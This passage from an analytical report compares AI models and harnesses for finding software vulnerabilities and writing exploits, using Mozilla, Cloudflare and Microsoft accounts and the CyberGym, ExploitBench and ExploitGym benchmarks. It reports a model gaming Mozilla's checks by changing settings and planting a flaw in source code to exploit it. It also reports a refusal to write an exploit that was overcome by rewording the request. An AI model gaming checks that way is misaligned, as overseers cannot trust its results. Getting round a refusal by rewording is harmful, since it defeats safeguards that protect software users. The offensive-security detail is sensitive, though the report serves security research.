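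The false alarms were harder to eliminate. Gemma's run ended with 30 findings, and clearbluejar checked them all against the source code. Only one was real, an unrelated programming error. An extra stage, in which the same model had to show that an attacker could reach each flaw, cut the list to five. Those five also appear to have been false alarms, which would mean that the stage discarded the one real error. When clearbluejar gave this stage the famous flaw separately, it kept the finding five times out of five, but clearbluejar had built the stage knowing which flaw it should keep.

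So AISLE's reply holds for the FreeBSD flaw. A simple harness can narrow the search enough for a small model to detect it, if someone repeats the scan and checks a list of mostly false findings.

### A minimum model quality

The OpenBSD flaw is a harder test of that reply. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that Fort does not claim in the follow-up to have rediscovered it. The review also says that Schneier, who has cited AISLE's research to argue that Mythos was hype, is apparently an adviser to the company.

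If a model has probability p of finding a flaw in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of finding it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, that chance is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 99 per cent after 500. Running a cheap model many times costs little, so by this formula a harness that keeps trying should find almost any flaw.

The programmer antirez argues that for some combinations of model and flaw, p is effectively zero. In his view, repeated runs eventually exhaust the ideas a model can have about a piece of code, and after that only a better model helps. His example is the OpenBSD flaw. He says weak models mention the missing check and the number overflow because both resemble familiar bugs, but they do not understand how the two combine to cause a crash. Somewhat stronger models, he says, often report nothing because they invent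 fewer problems but still cannot see the real one.

Antirez says he tried this himself, and he invites readers to repeat it with GPT-OSS-120b, which Fort gave an A+. The hint in Fort's prompt may explain the disagreement, but antirez does not say which models he tried or how many attempts he made. The grading method also matters. In one of Semgrep's runs, DeepSeek R1 got the top score from a keyword-based method because it mentioned all three ingredients of the flaw, even though it then concluded that the code was safe.

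A handful of failed attempts is not enough to rule out a smaller model, because failures cannot prove that p is zero. A model that succeeds half the time fails three times in a row one time in eight, so Vidoc's result for GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that the model can't find this flaw. Mythos Preview also needed many runs. Carlini and colleagues ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, and the run that found this flaw cost less than $50. Those runs focused on different files, so Mythos Preview's p for this flaw was not one in a thousand.

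More attempts also bring more false alarms. The best remedy is to require a test that triggers the flaw, but Fort's scanner does not require one.

### IronCurtain

Niels Provos, a security engineer who once worked at Google, had a personal interest in the OpenBSD flaw because he introduced it in 1998. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026), which the internet address registry APNIC republished in August, describes a search of whole codebases with his free harness, IronCurtain.

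An agent called the orchestrator reads a journal and decides which specialised agent should act next. It never reads the source code. Agents can add entries to the journal but cannot remove them. Each agent starts with an empty context window and gets what it needs from the journal and other saved files, so an investigation can continue after it has outgrown the context window.

When an agent suspects a flaw, the harness has it write a test that triggers it. The test that takes the least compute runs one function by itself with many different inputs, and most wrong guesses fail at this stage. If that test triggers the flaw, the agents can test several components together, and finally the complete system in a virtual machine (a simulated computer).

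IronCurtain did not reach that standard in its first trial. Provos pointed an early version at the old OpenBSD code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code. But the harness's container could not start OpenBSD, so the flaw went untested. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand in Claude Code. The model wrote a program that tried a wide range of inputs, narrowed the trigger down to a difference of two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion, and crashed a live copy of the system. Provos knew which flaw he was looking for, so this shows less about independent discovery than his later searches do.

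Provos used what he had learned to improve the harness's instructions and journal, and reports that the next investigations ran without steering. IronCurtain found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one, a media-handling program, Opus 4.6 found a flaw and confirmed it in a test of several components, but Provos had to help with the test of the full system.

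For another project, Provos replaced Claude with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and kept the same harness. GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in which the program truncates a number before using it to allocate memory, and wrote a test that confirmed it. To judge how serious the flaw was, Provos switched to Opus 4.7, because he considered it stronger for work of this depth, and guided the analysis himself.

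The GLM 5.1 result is good evidence that finding a serious flaw in well-tested software does not require a frontier model. It does not measure how far GLM 5.1 was behind Claude, because Provos tested it on a different library and reports no Claude run on that library. The token counts give some indication of the gap. A run with Opus (about $150) or Sonnet (about $30) used about 10 million tokens, while five runs with GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million because it needed more rounds to reach the same conclusion. Its lower price kept the cost near Sonnet's. A limit of 10 million tokens might have made GLM 5.1 look incapable of finding a flaw that it could find.

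GLM 5.1 ran on Z.AI's own computers. Provos also tried a smaller Qwen 3.5 model that might have run on an ordinary workstation, but it could not operate the workflow at all. He concludes that the harness needs a model of at least a certain quality to work, and that commodity models now meet that minimum.

A model seems to need to meet two minimum requirements, which a harness's design affects differently. It must be able to understand the flaw and to operate the harness. IronCurtain leaves the model to decide what to investigate next and to write working tests, which is demanding. Fort's scanner fixes the order of every step in advance, and much of its code interprets gpt-5.4-nano's badly formatted answers. A model that fails in IronCurtain might therefore still be useful in the scanner, although the scanner would miss flaws that only careful testing reveals. Fort expects it to miss many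 of the more complex logical bugs that AISLE has found by other means.

Other tests suggest that good open-weight models are now well above both floors for many ordinary flaws. Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models* compares eight models on the same web application, all run in the company's own harness, which was kept fixed. Open-weight models trailed the best frontier models by a narrow and shrinking gap. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger search by AgentFlow, a system that redesigns its own harness. Using an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters per token, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, all confirmed by the browser's maker. The search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, which is cheap for a government but not for a hobbyist.

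Some published comparisons deserve less weight. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th out of 17 at finding one kind of web flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing a number in a request. An open-weight model did better at a cost of $4.29 a run. But Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and ran it inside a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* says that AISLE's system matches Mythos at discovery. Maintainers have confirmed AISLE's findings, but the number of bugs a company finds also depends on how much it spends, so the count doesn't establish that the two are equal.

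As in penetration testing, harnesses for finding bugs may become simpler as models improve. PentesterLab (2026) reported in August that the team Winfunc was removing its harness's detailed instructions for tracing and reviewing possible flaws, because current models could do more of that reasoning themselves. Winfunc kept the parts of the harness that coordinate the work, remove duplicates and validate findings.

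### Nine planted flaws and a very small model

The most extreme claim for the harness comes from an experiment by Riegler and colleagues. They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws of different types in it, and searched it with seven agents that all ran a model of only 1.2 billion parameters. The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. When they removed the pipeline's handmade parts and ran the same model on the same program, the model pointed to the faulty line for two of the flaws, but none of the inputs it wrote triggered a flaw.

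The handmade parts were a set of text patterns typical of dangerous code, ready-made test inputs, and a table that matched each pattern to a type of flaw. A standard tool monitored the program's memory and reported crashes. According to the paper, runs with the test inputs exposed seven of the nine flaws. A text search for risky multiplications found the eighth, and another search found the ninth, a password written into the code. The model also pointed to the password, its only credited contribution. Without the handmade inputs, the model wrote tests with placeholder text and unfinished commands.

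Comparing nine with zero slightly understates the model's performance. The nine include flaws found by reading the code, while the zero counts only crashes, and a password written into the code cannot cause a crash. Most of the gap remains when both sides are counted the same way, with seven flaws against none found by running the program, and four against two found by reading the code.

The researchers had also developed the pipeline over five versions against these same nine flaws. One early version reported a perfect score because it read the names of the flaws from comments in the code. After they corrected that, a team of five agents scored eight out of nine. They then added a search for the kind of multiplication that caused the missed flaw, and a team of seven agents scored nine. They acknowledge that the result is little guide to performance on other software, and they don't claim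 that systems matter more than models.

It would therefore be wrong to say that a 1.2-billion-parameter model found nine flaws. The experiment did not include a run of the full pipeline without a model. Judging by the paper's list, that run would have found nearly all of them. If it had found all nine, the model would have added nothing to the pipeline's score. Crediting the model would repeat the mistake exposed earlier, when a script without a language model almost matched two frontier models at collecting trade records.

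A harness can thus score well with a model that is far below the minimum, but only on flaws its builders anticipated. The experiment differs in this way from AISLE's kernel scan and IronCurtain's run with GLM 5.1. Those harnesses also contained a lot of human knowledge, such as which kinds of memory error to look for and how to test them, but that knowledge applied to software in general.

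## Bug-finding at Mozilla, Cloudflare and Microsoft

In May 2026, Mozilla, Cloudflare and Microsoft each described how they searched their own software for bugs with AI. Their engineers had to deal with everything the agents reported, so they had a strong reason to filter out false alarms. Mozilla and Cloudflare each ran several models in its own harness, which should help isolate the model's effect. Microsoft compared its harness with other systems on a public benchmark.

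### Mozilla's pipeline

Mozilla's project grew out of an earlier one by Anthropic, which spent two weeks using Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for bugs. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these high severity.

Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its existing fuzzing system, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something crashes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the result. Brian Grinstead, an engineer who co-wrote that account, gave more detail in the Lenny's Newsletter interview *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*.

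Firefox has tens of thousands of files, so a model first scores them to decide which to search. According to Grinstead, the score depends on how likely a file is to contain a memory error and how easily a web page could reach it. The harness then starts many agents on separate virtual machines and gives each a target file. The prompt tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test. The model writes a web page that should trigger the bug, and the harness opens the page in a version of Firefox that reports memory errors. If Firefox reports no error, the model tries again. Grinstead said that one 15-year-old bug took fourteen attempts.

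A second agent checks each success for cheating. Some tests work only because the model has changed a setting that no real user would change. Grinstead recalled a case where the model added a flaw to the source code to exploit it. The pipeline also removes duplicates before Mozilla's engineers assess and repair what is left.

One of the bugs resembles the oversized-picture bug in the invented bug hunt. A web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows could overflow a 16-bit number that Firefox used for layout. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years.

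Mozilla began with Opus 4.6 and later ran Mythos Preview in the same pipeline. It says changing models is trivial once the pipeline exists. In its experience, a better model finds more possible bugs, writes better tests for them and explains them more clearly.

### The jump in April

The table shows how many security fixes Mozilla shipped each month, using numbers that Willison (2026), a software developer, transcribed from Mozilla's chart.

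| Period | Firefox security fixes |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 (lowest 17, highest 31) |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in April. It credits Mythos Preview with 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150. People outside Mozilla reported another 41. Mozilla divides the other 111 roughly into thirds: those Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, those other models found in the same pipeline, and those found by other methods such as fuzzing. That brings Mythos Preview's total to about 308. The remaining 115 are still more than five times the monthly average for 2025.

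Of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means ordinary browsing could trigger the bug. Mozilla assigns it from symptoms such as certain memory errors, usually without building an exploit to check, so the 180 high-severity bugs should not be counted as working attacks. An attacker also normally has to combine several flaws to take over the computer, because Firefox runs each site's code in a sandbox, a process with few privileges.

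The model may not explain all of the rise from 76 fixes to 423, because much else changed at about the same time. Mozilla tuned its prompts, added software to coordinate the agents and spread the work over many machines. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Their number matters because the chart counts fixes in the month they ship, so April's total depends on how fast engineers could repair bugs as well as on how many the agents found.

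Spending probably rose too. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by the AI research group Epoch AI, notes that Project Glasswing offered its members, including Mozilla, up to $100 million in credits altogether. Mozilla does not report how many runs or tokens it used with each model. Mythos Preview led to 308 fixes, against about 37 from other models in April, but part of that gap could be because Mozilla ran Mythos Preview more.

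On the other hand, Opus 4.6 had searched Firefox first, so Mozilla had already fixed many of the easier bugs before Mythos Preview searched. This makes Mythos Preview's result more impressive.

Grinstead splits the credit between the model and the harness "close to 50-50". He gave this as a quick answer to an interviewer and did not measure it. Even good measurements would not give a single correct split if the model and the harness interacted. His estimate is still useful as the opinion of someone who saw the pipeline work with both models and had no obvious reason to play down either the model or the harness.

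Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant, objected that Mozilla had not shown that Mythos Preview could find bugs cheaper models or existing tools would miss. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), he called Mozilla's reasoning circular. In his own test, which took two minutes and cost 75 cents, he found eight vulnerabilities, two of which matched bugs credited to Mythos Preview.

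Ottenheimer is right that the comparison is missing. His test suggests that a much cheaper search could have found some of the 271 bugs, but it is weak evidence about the other 269, because a short search tends to find the easiest bugs. To measure the model's effect, Mozilla would need to rerun both models on a single old version of Firefox under equal conditions.

### One flaw in curl

Mythos Preview did much less well on curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and most other connected devices. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to the model but never received it, and someone else ran the scan for him. As Stenberg recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and other posts from May, the scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours checking them and agreed with only one, which it rated as low severity.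 Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more issues, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools had. But scanners from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, perhaps a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that this left fewer and harder bugs for Mythos to find.

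Curl is also much smaller than Firefox, with about 176,000 lines of code compared with tens of millions. One flaw in 176,000 lines is the same rate as 271 in 48 million, so the results are closer than they look, although a rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain.

Later findings in curl cast doubt on Epoch AI's interpretation of the Mythos Preview result. Epoch AI took it as a sign that earlier AI systems had already found everything there that Mythos Preview could have found. Later in May, Stenberg reported that the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record. At most one of these came from the Mythos scan. Stenberg says that security researchers now use AI extensively and that their reports have become much better. If most of the other flaws were already in the code on the day of the scan, the scan missed many more flaws than it found.

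The harness may be part of the reason. According to the scan's notes, agents read files in parallel, and the main session then checked every finding against the source code. The notes contain no record of running tests that would trigger a flaw, which was the central step at Mozilla. But the other researchers also had more time and together made many more attempts, so we can't tell from the curl result how much a better harness would have helped.

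### Recorded vulnerabilities and spending

Epoch AI looked for a wider effect by counting the high and critical vulnerabilities publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations. In April the count was 142 per cent above a 2025 baseline, and in May it was 262 per cent above.

The rise coincides with the release of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI warns that a surge in spending might explain it. Anthropic's credits paid for a lot of searching, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Suppose an organisation spent $10,000 one month on searches with an older model and found ten flaws. If it spent $40,000 the next month and found 30, its count would triple without any improvement in the model. To separate the two explanations, Epoch AI would need to know how much each organisation spent on each model.

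The delay between finding a flaw and publishing it makes the increase harder to interpret. Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities a lagging indicator because the details stay private until users have had time to update their software. Some of the flaws that organisations published in April must therefore have been found weeks or months earlier, possibly with older models. Microsoft's April and May updates covered 16 Windows flaws it had found with MDASH, which it says used generally available models.

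Companies also differ in how they assign CVEs, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Mozilla grouped 316 internally reported bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVEs, while Microsoft gave each of its 16 flaws its own. A chart of CVEs can therefore leave out most of a large increase at one company while showing all of a small increase at another.

Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. It is more confident that the model is better at writing exploits, and it also thinks the model raises fewer false alarms and judges the severity of flaws better. The last two advantages could matter a lot in practice, because someone has to check every finding. Fort's cheap scan of FreeBSD produced hundreds of findings, most of which nobody examined.

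### Cloudflare's eight stages

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) explains that the company had first tried an ordinary coding agent. That agent followed one idea at a time, and its context window soon filled up. Cloudflare estimates that a single session could usefully cover perhaps a tenth of one per cent of a repository with 100,000 lines. It therefore built a harness with eight stages:

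1. Recon: an agent reads the repository and describes how to build the software, where outside input enters and which parts trust one another. It also draws up the first list of tasks.
2. Hunt: about fifty agents work at once, each looking for one type of attack in one part of the code. They can write, compile and run tests.
3. Validate: a separate agent with a different prompt tries to disprove each finding. It cannot report any findings of its own.
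4. Gapfill: the harness sends agents back to areas that the hunters touched but did not search thoroughly. This counters a model's tendency to keep looking for the types of flaw it has already found.
5. Dedupe: the harness merges findings that have the same underlying cause.
6. Trace: when a shared library contains a flaw, agents examine each program that uses the library to see whether an attacker's input could reach it. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage.
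7. Feedback: each flaw that an attacker could reach becomes a new task for the hunters in the affected program.
8. Report: an agent writes up the finding in a fixed format and submits it to a searchable system.

Cloudflare also tried other leading models in this harness. They caught a good share of the bugs that Mythos Preview had found, and some reasoned further than the company had expected. They typically identified an interesting bug, explained well why it mattered, and then stopped without showing whether an attacker could exploit it. Mythos Preview was the only model that Cloudflare credits with combining several minor flaws into a working attack. For example, an attacker might exploit a program that keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it to read and change other parts of memory, then use that access to make the program run the attacker's commands.

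If this is right, the choice of model inside Cloudflare's harness made a modest difference to finding bugs and a large difference to building exploits. However, the company gives no numbers, and the comparison favoured Mythos Preview because Cloudflare had used that model to adapt the harness to the model's own strengths. Another model might have done better in a harness built around it.

The safeguards also differed. Cloudflare's version of Mythos Preview lacked the additional safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI put on generally available models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Such safeguards are most likely to stop a model when it moves from describing a flaw to writing an attack, which is where the other models stopped. Cloudflare does not attribute the unfinished attacks to safeguards, but its account does not rule out that explanation. Even Mythos Preview sometimes refused requests. It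 once confirmed several serious memory flaws but then declined to write a demonstration exploit, and gave a different answer when Cloudflare reworded the request.

Cloudflare's experience with the ordinary coding agent is evidence that the harness matters. The company has only a limited commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells website protection and not its bug-finding system. But it does not report how many flaws Mythos Preview found with the ordinary agent and with the eight-stage system, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

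### Microsoft's MDASH

Before MDASH's agents look for flaws, the harness indexes the code and analyzes past changes to identify where an attacker might get in. Microsoft's specialists can also add knowledge that a general model is unlikely to have. One add-on contains the rules for building a valid log file for CLFS, a Windows logging component. If a test file breaks those rules, Windows might reject it before reaching the suspected flaw.

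One flaw Microsoft describes was in the Windows service that sets up encryption keys for private network connections. The service copied a record containing the address of a block of memory but didn't copy the block itself, so both records pointed to the same block. When the service had finished with the records, it released the block twice, which can corrupt memory and let an attacker run code. An attacker could trigger this on a vulnerable machine with two network packets, without logging in.

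The evidence for this flaw was spread across six files. The best clue was another part of the code where the programmers had handled the same kind of copy correctly. Microsoft argues that a harness with a single model would miss such a flaw, while MDASH's agents look for this type of inconsistency. That is plausible, but Microsoft does not report running a simpler harness on the same code.

Microsoft also tested MDASH on flaws it already knew about. MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a small driver that Microsoft uses for job interviews, with no false alarms. Microsoft had never published the driver, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. MDASH also found 96 per cent of 28 past vulnerabilities in CLFS and all seven in the main Windows networking component. These two results are weaker evidence, because Microsoft designed the agents by studying past vulnerabilities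 and their fixes. Microsoft itself says the results do not predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

The 16 new Windows flaws, four of which Microsoft rated critical, avoid this problem. They show that generally available models in a good harness can find serious flaws in heavily reviewed software, but not how many of them the same models would have found in a simpler harness.

MDASH's most noticed result was a score of 88.45 per cent on CyberGym, against 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. Microsoft took this as a sign that the harness contributes substantially, because MDASH had used models that anyone could buy.

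However, the two scores come from different harnesses and different models. MDASH combines several models and may have spent far more on each task. Comparing the same model inside and outside MDASH would be more informative. Microsoft later listed GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex as its best combination for MDASH at the time. GPT-5.4's published CyberGym score outside MDASH was 66.3 per cent. If Microsoft used the same combination in May, MDASH added about 22 points to GPT-5.4's score. That gain includes any benefit from the extra models and computation, but it is better evidence for the harness than the five-point lead over Mythos Preview.

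### What CyberGym counts

CyberGym contains 1,507 tasks based on old vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. Most companies report results for Level 1, the default setting, in which the agent gets the faulty code and a description of the flaw. The evaluators run the agent's input on both the faulty and the repaired version, and the input normally counts only if it crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one.

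In the invented photo program, the description might mention a mistake in how the program calculates a picture's size. A photo that crashed the program because of a different flaw would probably crash the repaired version too, so it would not count. The test therefore measures whether an agent can reproduce a flaw that somebody has already found and described. Companies often present the scores as if they measured how well an agent finds unknown flaws.

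Scores on the CyberGym benchmark have risen very fast. In the first tests of AI agents, reported in *CyberGym* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best combinations of model and harness solved about 20 per cent of the tasks. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, puts the best single model at the benchmark's launch in June 2025 at 17.9 per cent. Mythos Preview reached 83.1 per cent in April 2026.

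On 27 July 2026, Microsoft announced a score of 96 per cent for MDASH with a new model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Microsoft described this as 12 points above Mythos. By 13 August it had removed that figure from the announcement and added an explanation of three different scores:

| What counts as a success | MDASH with the new model |
|---|---|
| Any input that crashes the program, through any flaw | 96% |
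| At least one of the agent's inputs triggers the described flaw | 90.4% |
| The one input that the agent finally chooses triggers the described flaw | 86.3% |

Microsoft confirms that its score on the public CyberGym leaderboard is 86.3 per cent. That is the figure to compare with other entries scored under the rule CyberGym introduced in July, which requires the agent to choose a single input. Mythos Preview's 83.1 per cent predates that rule, so even the remaining gap of about three points is only a rough comparison.

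MDASH's 96 per cent should not be compared with Mythos Preview's 83.1 per cent, because the MDASH figure includes crashes from flaws other than the one being tested. Epoch AI cites a report by Anthropic that frontier models cause a crash in at least 95 per cent of the tasks when any flaw counts, so MDASH had almost no lead on that measure.

Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) seems to mix measures in the same way. It states that using the new model for 80 per cent of the models in MDASH raised the CyberGym score from 88.4 to 95.95 per cent. The 95.95 per cent counts any crash, but the 88.4 per cent came from the leaderboard in May, when CyberGym ranked systems by how often they reproduced the described flaw. The closest match to the 88.4 per cent is probably the 90.4 per cent, which would make the improvement about two points instead of more than seven.

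Microsoft says that the new combination costs half as much as its previous best. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash uses only 5 billion parameters for each token, and the harness can send it up to 90 per cent of the tasks, saving GPT-5.4 for the hardest ones. So a small model can handle most of MDASH's tasks without lowering the score, at least on flaws that somebody has already described.

But Microsoft trained this small model for security work and developed it together with MDASH, so unlike an ordinary small model, it has already been trained for some of what the harness requires. In a simple harness without MDASH, it scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits.

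### Why the test is nearly saturated

Epoch AI found that about 5 per cent of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. It therefore treats 95 per cent as the highest achievable score, but suspects the real limit is lower. The instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts, so an agent may submit a valid crash caused by a different flaw and still fail.

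Microsoft's own analysis of MDASH's failures in May supports the same conclusion. In 82 per cent of the cases where the agents searched the wrong part of the code, the description was vague and named neither a function nor a file. Other attempts failed because the agent had formatted its input for one fuzzing tool when the task required another tool's format. Depthfirst found similar problems and argues that the difference between scores of 90 and 95 per cent may mostly show how well a company has adapted its system to the benchmark.

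A five-point lead can also disappear when a score is revised. Epoch AI raised its figure for Opus 4.6 from 67 to 74 per cent after Anthropic revised the score. That change, for the same model, was larger than MDASH's lead over Mythos Preview in May.

Researchers have begun to replace CyberGym. According to depthfirst, its creators have built a version with 920 tasks in which an agent must find, trigger and repair a flaw. Vals AI uses vulnerabilities more recent than CyberGym's and runs every model in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. That makes its scores a better measure of the difference between models, though they don't measure how much any of those models would gain from a system like MDASH.

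## Writing exploits with the harness held fixed

CyberGym counts a crash as a success, but a crash alone usually lets an attacker do nothing more than stop the program. In May 2026, researchers published two large tests of the next stage, writing a working exploit. Both ran several models in the same harness, so they isolate the model's effect better than the company reports do.

### From a crash to control

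In the invented bug hunt, an oversized photo made the program write past the memory it had reserved. The extra data only has to land somewhere harmful to crash the program. To take control, the attacker must get something useful into that part of memory and then overwrite it with exactly the right values. Modern systems make this difficult by loading programs at random addresses, so the attacker first has to make the program reveal where things are. Browsers add sandboxes, so an attacker who has corrupted memory inside one still needs a way out.

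Writing an exploit also gives a model less useful feedback than looking for flaws does. In a search for flaws, a crash probably means the model has found one, but most failed exploit attempts also end in a crash, and the model has to work out which step went wrong.

Each step of an exploit depends on the ones before it. If an exploit needs five steps and a model completes each one 60 per cent of the time, it finishes about 8 per cent of its exploits. At 90 per cent per step, it finishes 59 per cent. A moderate improvement at every step can therefore look like a sudden leap in the number of finished exploits.

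Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test called OSS-Fuzz that measures both discovery and exploitation. The model gets a fully patched open-source program with no hint about where a flaw might be, and must find one and get as far as it can towards an exploit. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused at least a memory error in 79.4, 80.0 and 78.7 per cent of trials. But they reached the top grade, control over what the program does next, on only 4, 13 and 17 targets out of roughly 830. The models found flaws at nearly the same rate but differed about fourfold in how often they gained this control. The discovery rates may be so similar partly because the remaining programs had no flaw that any of the models could find.

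### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and related browsers. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw. The models received the vulnerable source code, the official fix and a short description, so they did not have to find the flaws themselves. V8's normal defences stayed on. Every model had the same instructions, the same six tools and 300 turns (a turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool). Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

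The test grades 16 capabilities in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, gaining some control over memory outside it, and finally taking over the program and running the model's own code. The sandbox isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects. An automatic grader checks each capability several times with different random values, so a model can't get credit by copying an address from an earlier run. The grader rejected 429 submissions that relied on a fixed address.

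Lee and Brumley also tried two changes to the harness. In one, the harness nudged the model with a message when the model had submitted nothing for a long time, was running out of turns or tried to stop early. In the other, used only for GPT-5.5, they replaced their harness with OpenAI's Codex. For each model, the table shows the number of the 41 flaws on which it demonstrated at least one capability in a tier, and the number on which it achieved full code execution.

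| Model and harness | Triggered the flaw | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, common harness | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview, with nudges | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5, common harness | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, with nudges | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7, common harness | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
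| Opus 4.7, with nudges | 27 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, common harness | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with nudges | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues combine the runs with and without nudges and credit Mythos Preview with full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. That implies it exploited 13 flaws both with and without nudges, five only without them and three only with them. Chance could explain much of this difference, because Mythos Preview typically succeeded in only two of its three attempts on flaws it could exploit.

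No other model fully exploited any flaw in the common harness, with or without nudges. Lee and Brumley report one success for GPT-5.5 in Codex. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported two of 41 as the best result in a proprietary harness. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, also credits GPT-5.5 with two.

With the harness fixed, replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview raised the number of full exploits from 0 to 18, a model effect of 44 percentage points. Moving GPT-5.5 to Codex raised the number from 0 to one or two, a harness effect of 2 to 5 percentage points. Nudges did not change GPT-5.5's total and lowered Mythos Preview's by two. By this measure, the model effect was at least nine times as large as the harness effect.

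However, a harness's benefits can be hard to see when counts are near zero, so the earlier tiers are more informative. Inside the sandbox, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13 flaws in the common harness and 22 with nudges, while Mythos Preview succeeded on 35 in the common harness. The nudges therefore closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the models, or a little over a third when measured in log-odds. Outside the sandbox, the nudges closed none of the gap, and GPT-5.5's count fell from two to one.

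A few automatic messages thus had a large effect halfway through the task and almost none near the end. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same messages halved the count inside the sandbox, partly because technical failures cut short more of its runs.

The flaw GPT-5.5 exploited in Codex was one it had nearly exploited in the common harness, where it did everything except run its own code. Codex helped it complete that last step. Mythos Preview exploited the same flaw in all three of its attempts.

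Codex made a bigger difference to cost. It reduced the average price of a GPT-5.5 attempt from $51 to $10, while an attempt with Mythos Preview cost $204. The models had the same turn limit, but for the price of one Mythos Preview attempt, an attacker could make 20 attempts with GPT-5.5 in Codex. Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget would help the weaker models much, because those models' failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. This is good evidence that longer attempts would not help much, but weaker evidence about whether more attempts would.

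Safeguards may have widened the gap between models. Lee and Brumley used the public models through their ordinary commercial interfaces, and Anthropic warns that scores obtained this way may not be comparable with scores obtained with safeguards off. Accounts also differ on who ran the test. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits but was not involved in the measurements. They published transcripts only for the public models, so outsiders cannot check Mythos Preview's runs in the same way.

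In one of those runs, which particularly impressed Lee, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that he and the author of an earlier exploit for the same flaw had once discussed and dismissed as too complex. Its exploit was more reliable than the public ones. In AISLE's test, smaller models missed a similarly inventive step, and at Cloudflare, other leading models usually stopped before turning flaws into a working attack.

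### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 898 known flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have and read a secret file. A second AI agent checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw. The team included researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and ran the main test with the providers' safety filters off.

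The researchers also ran the main test with standard defences, such as random memory addresses and the V8 sandbox, turned off. They then turned the defences on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Harness | Model | Intended flaw | Any flaw | Intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
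| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
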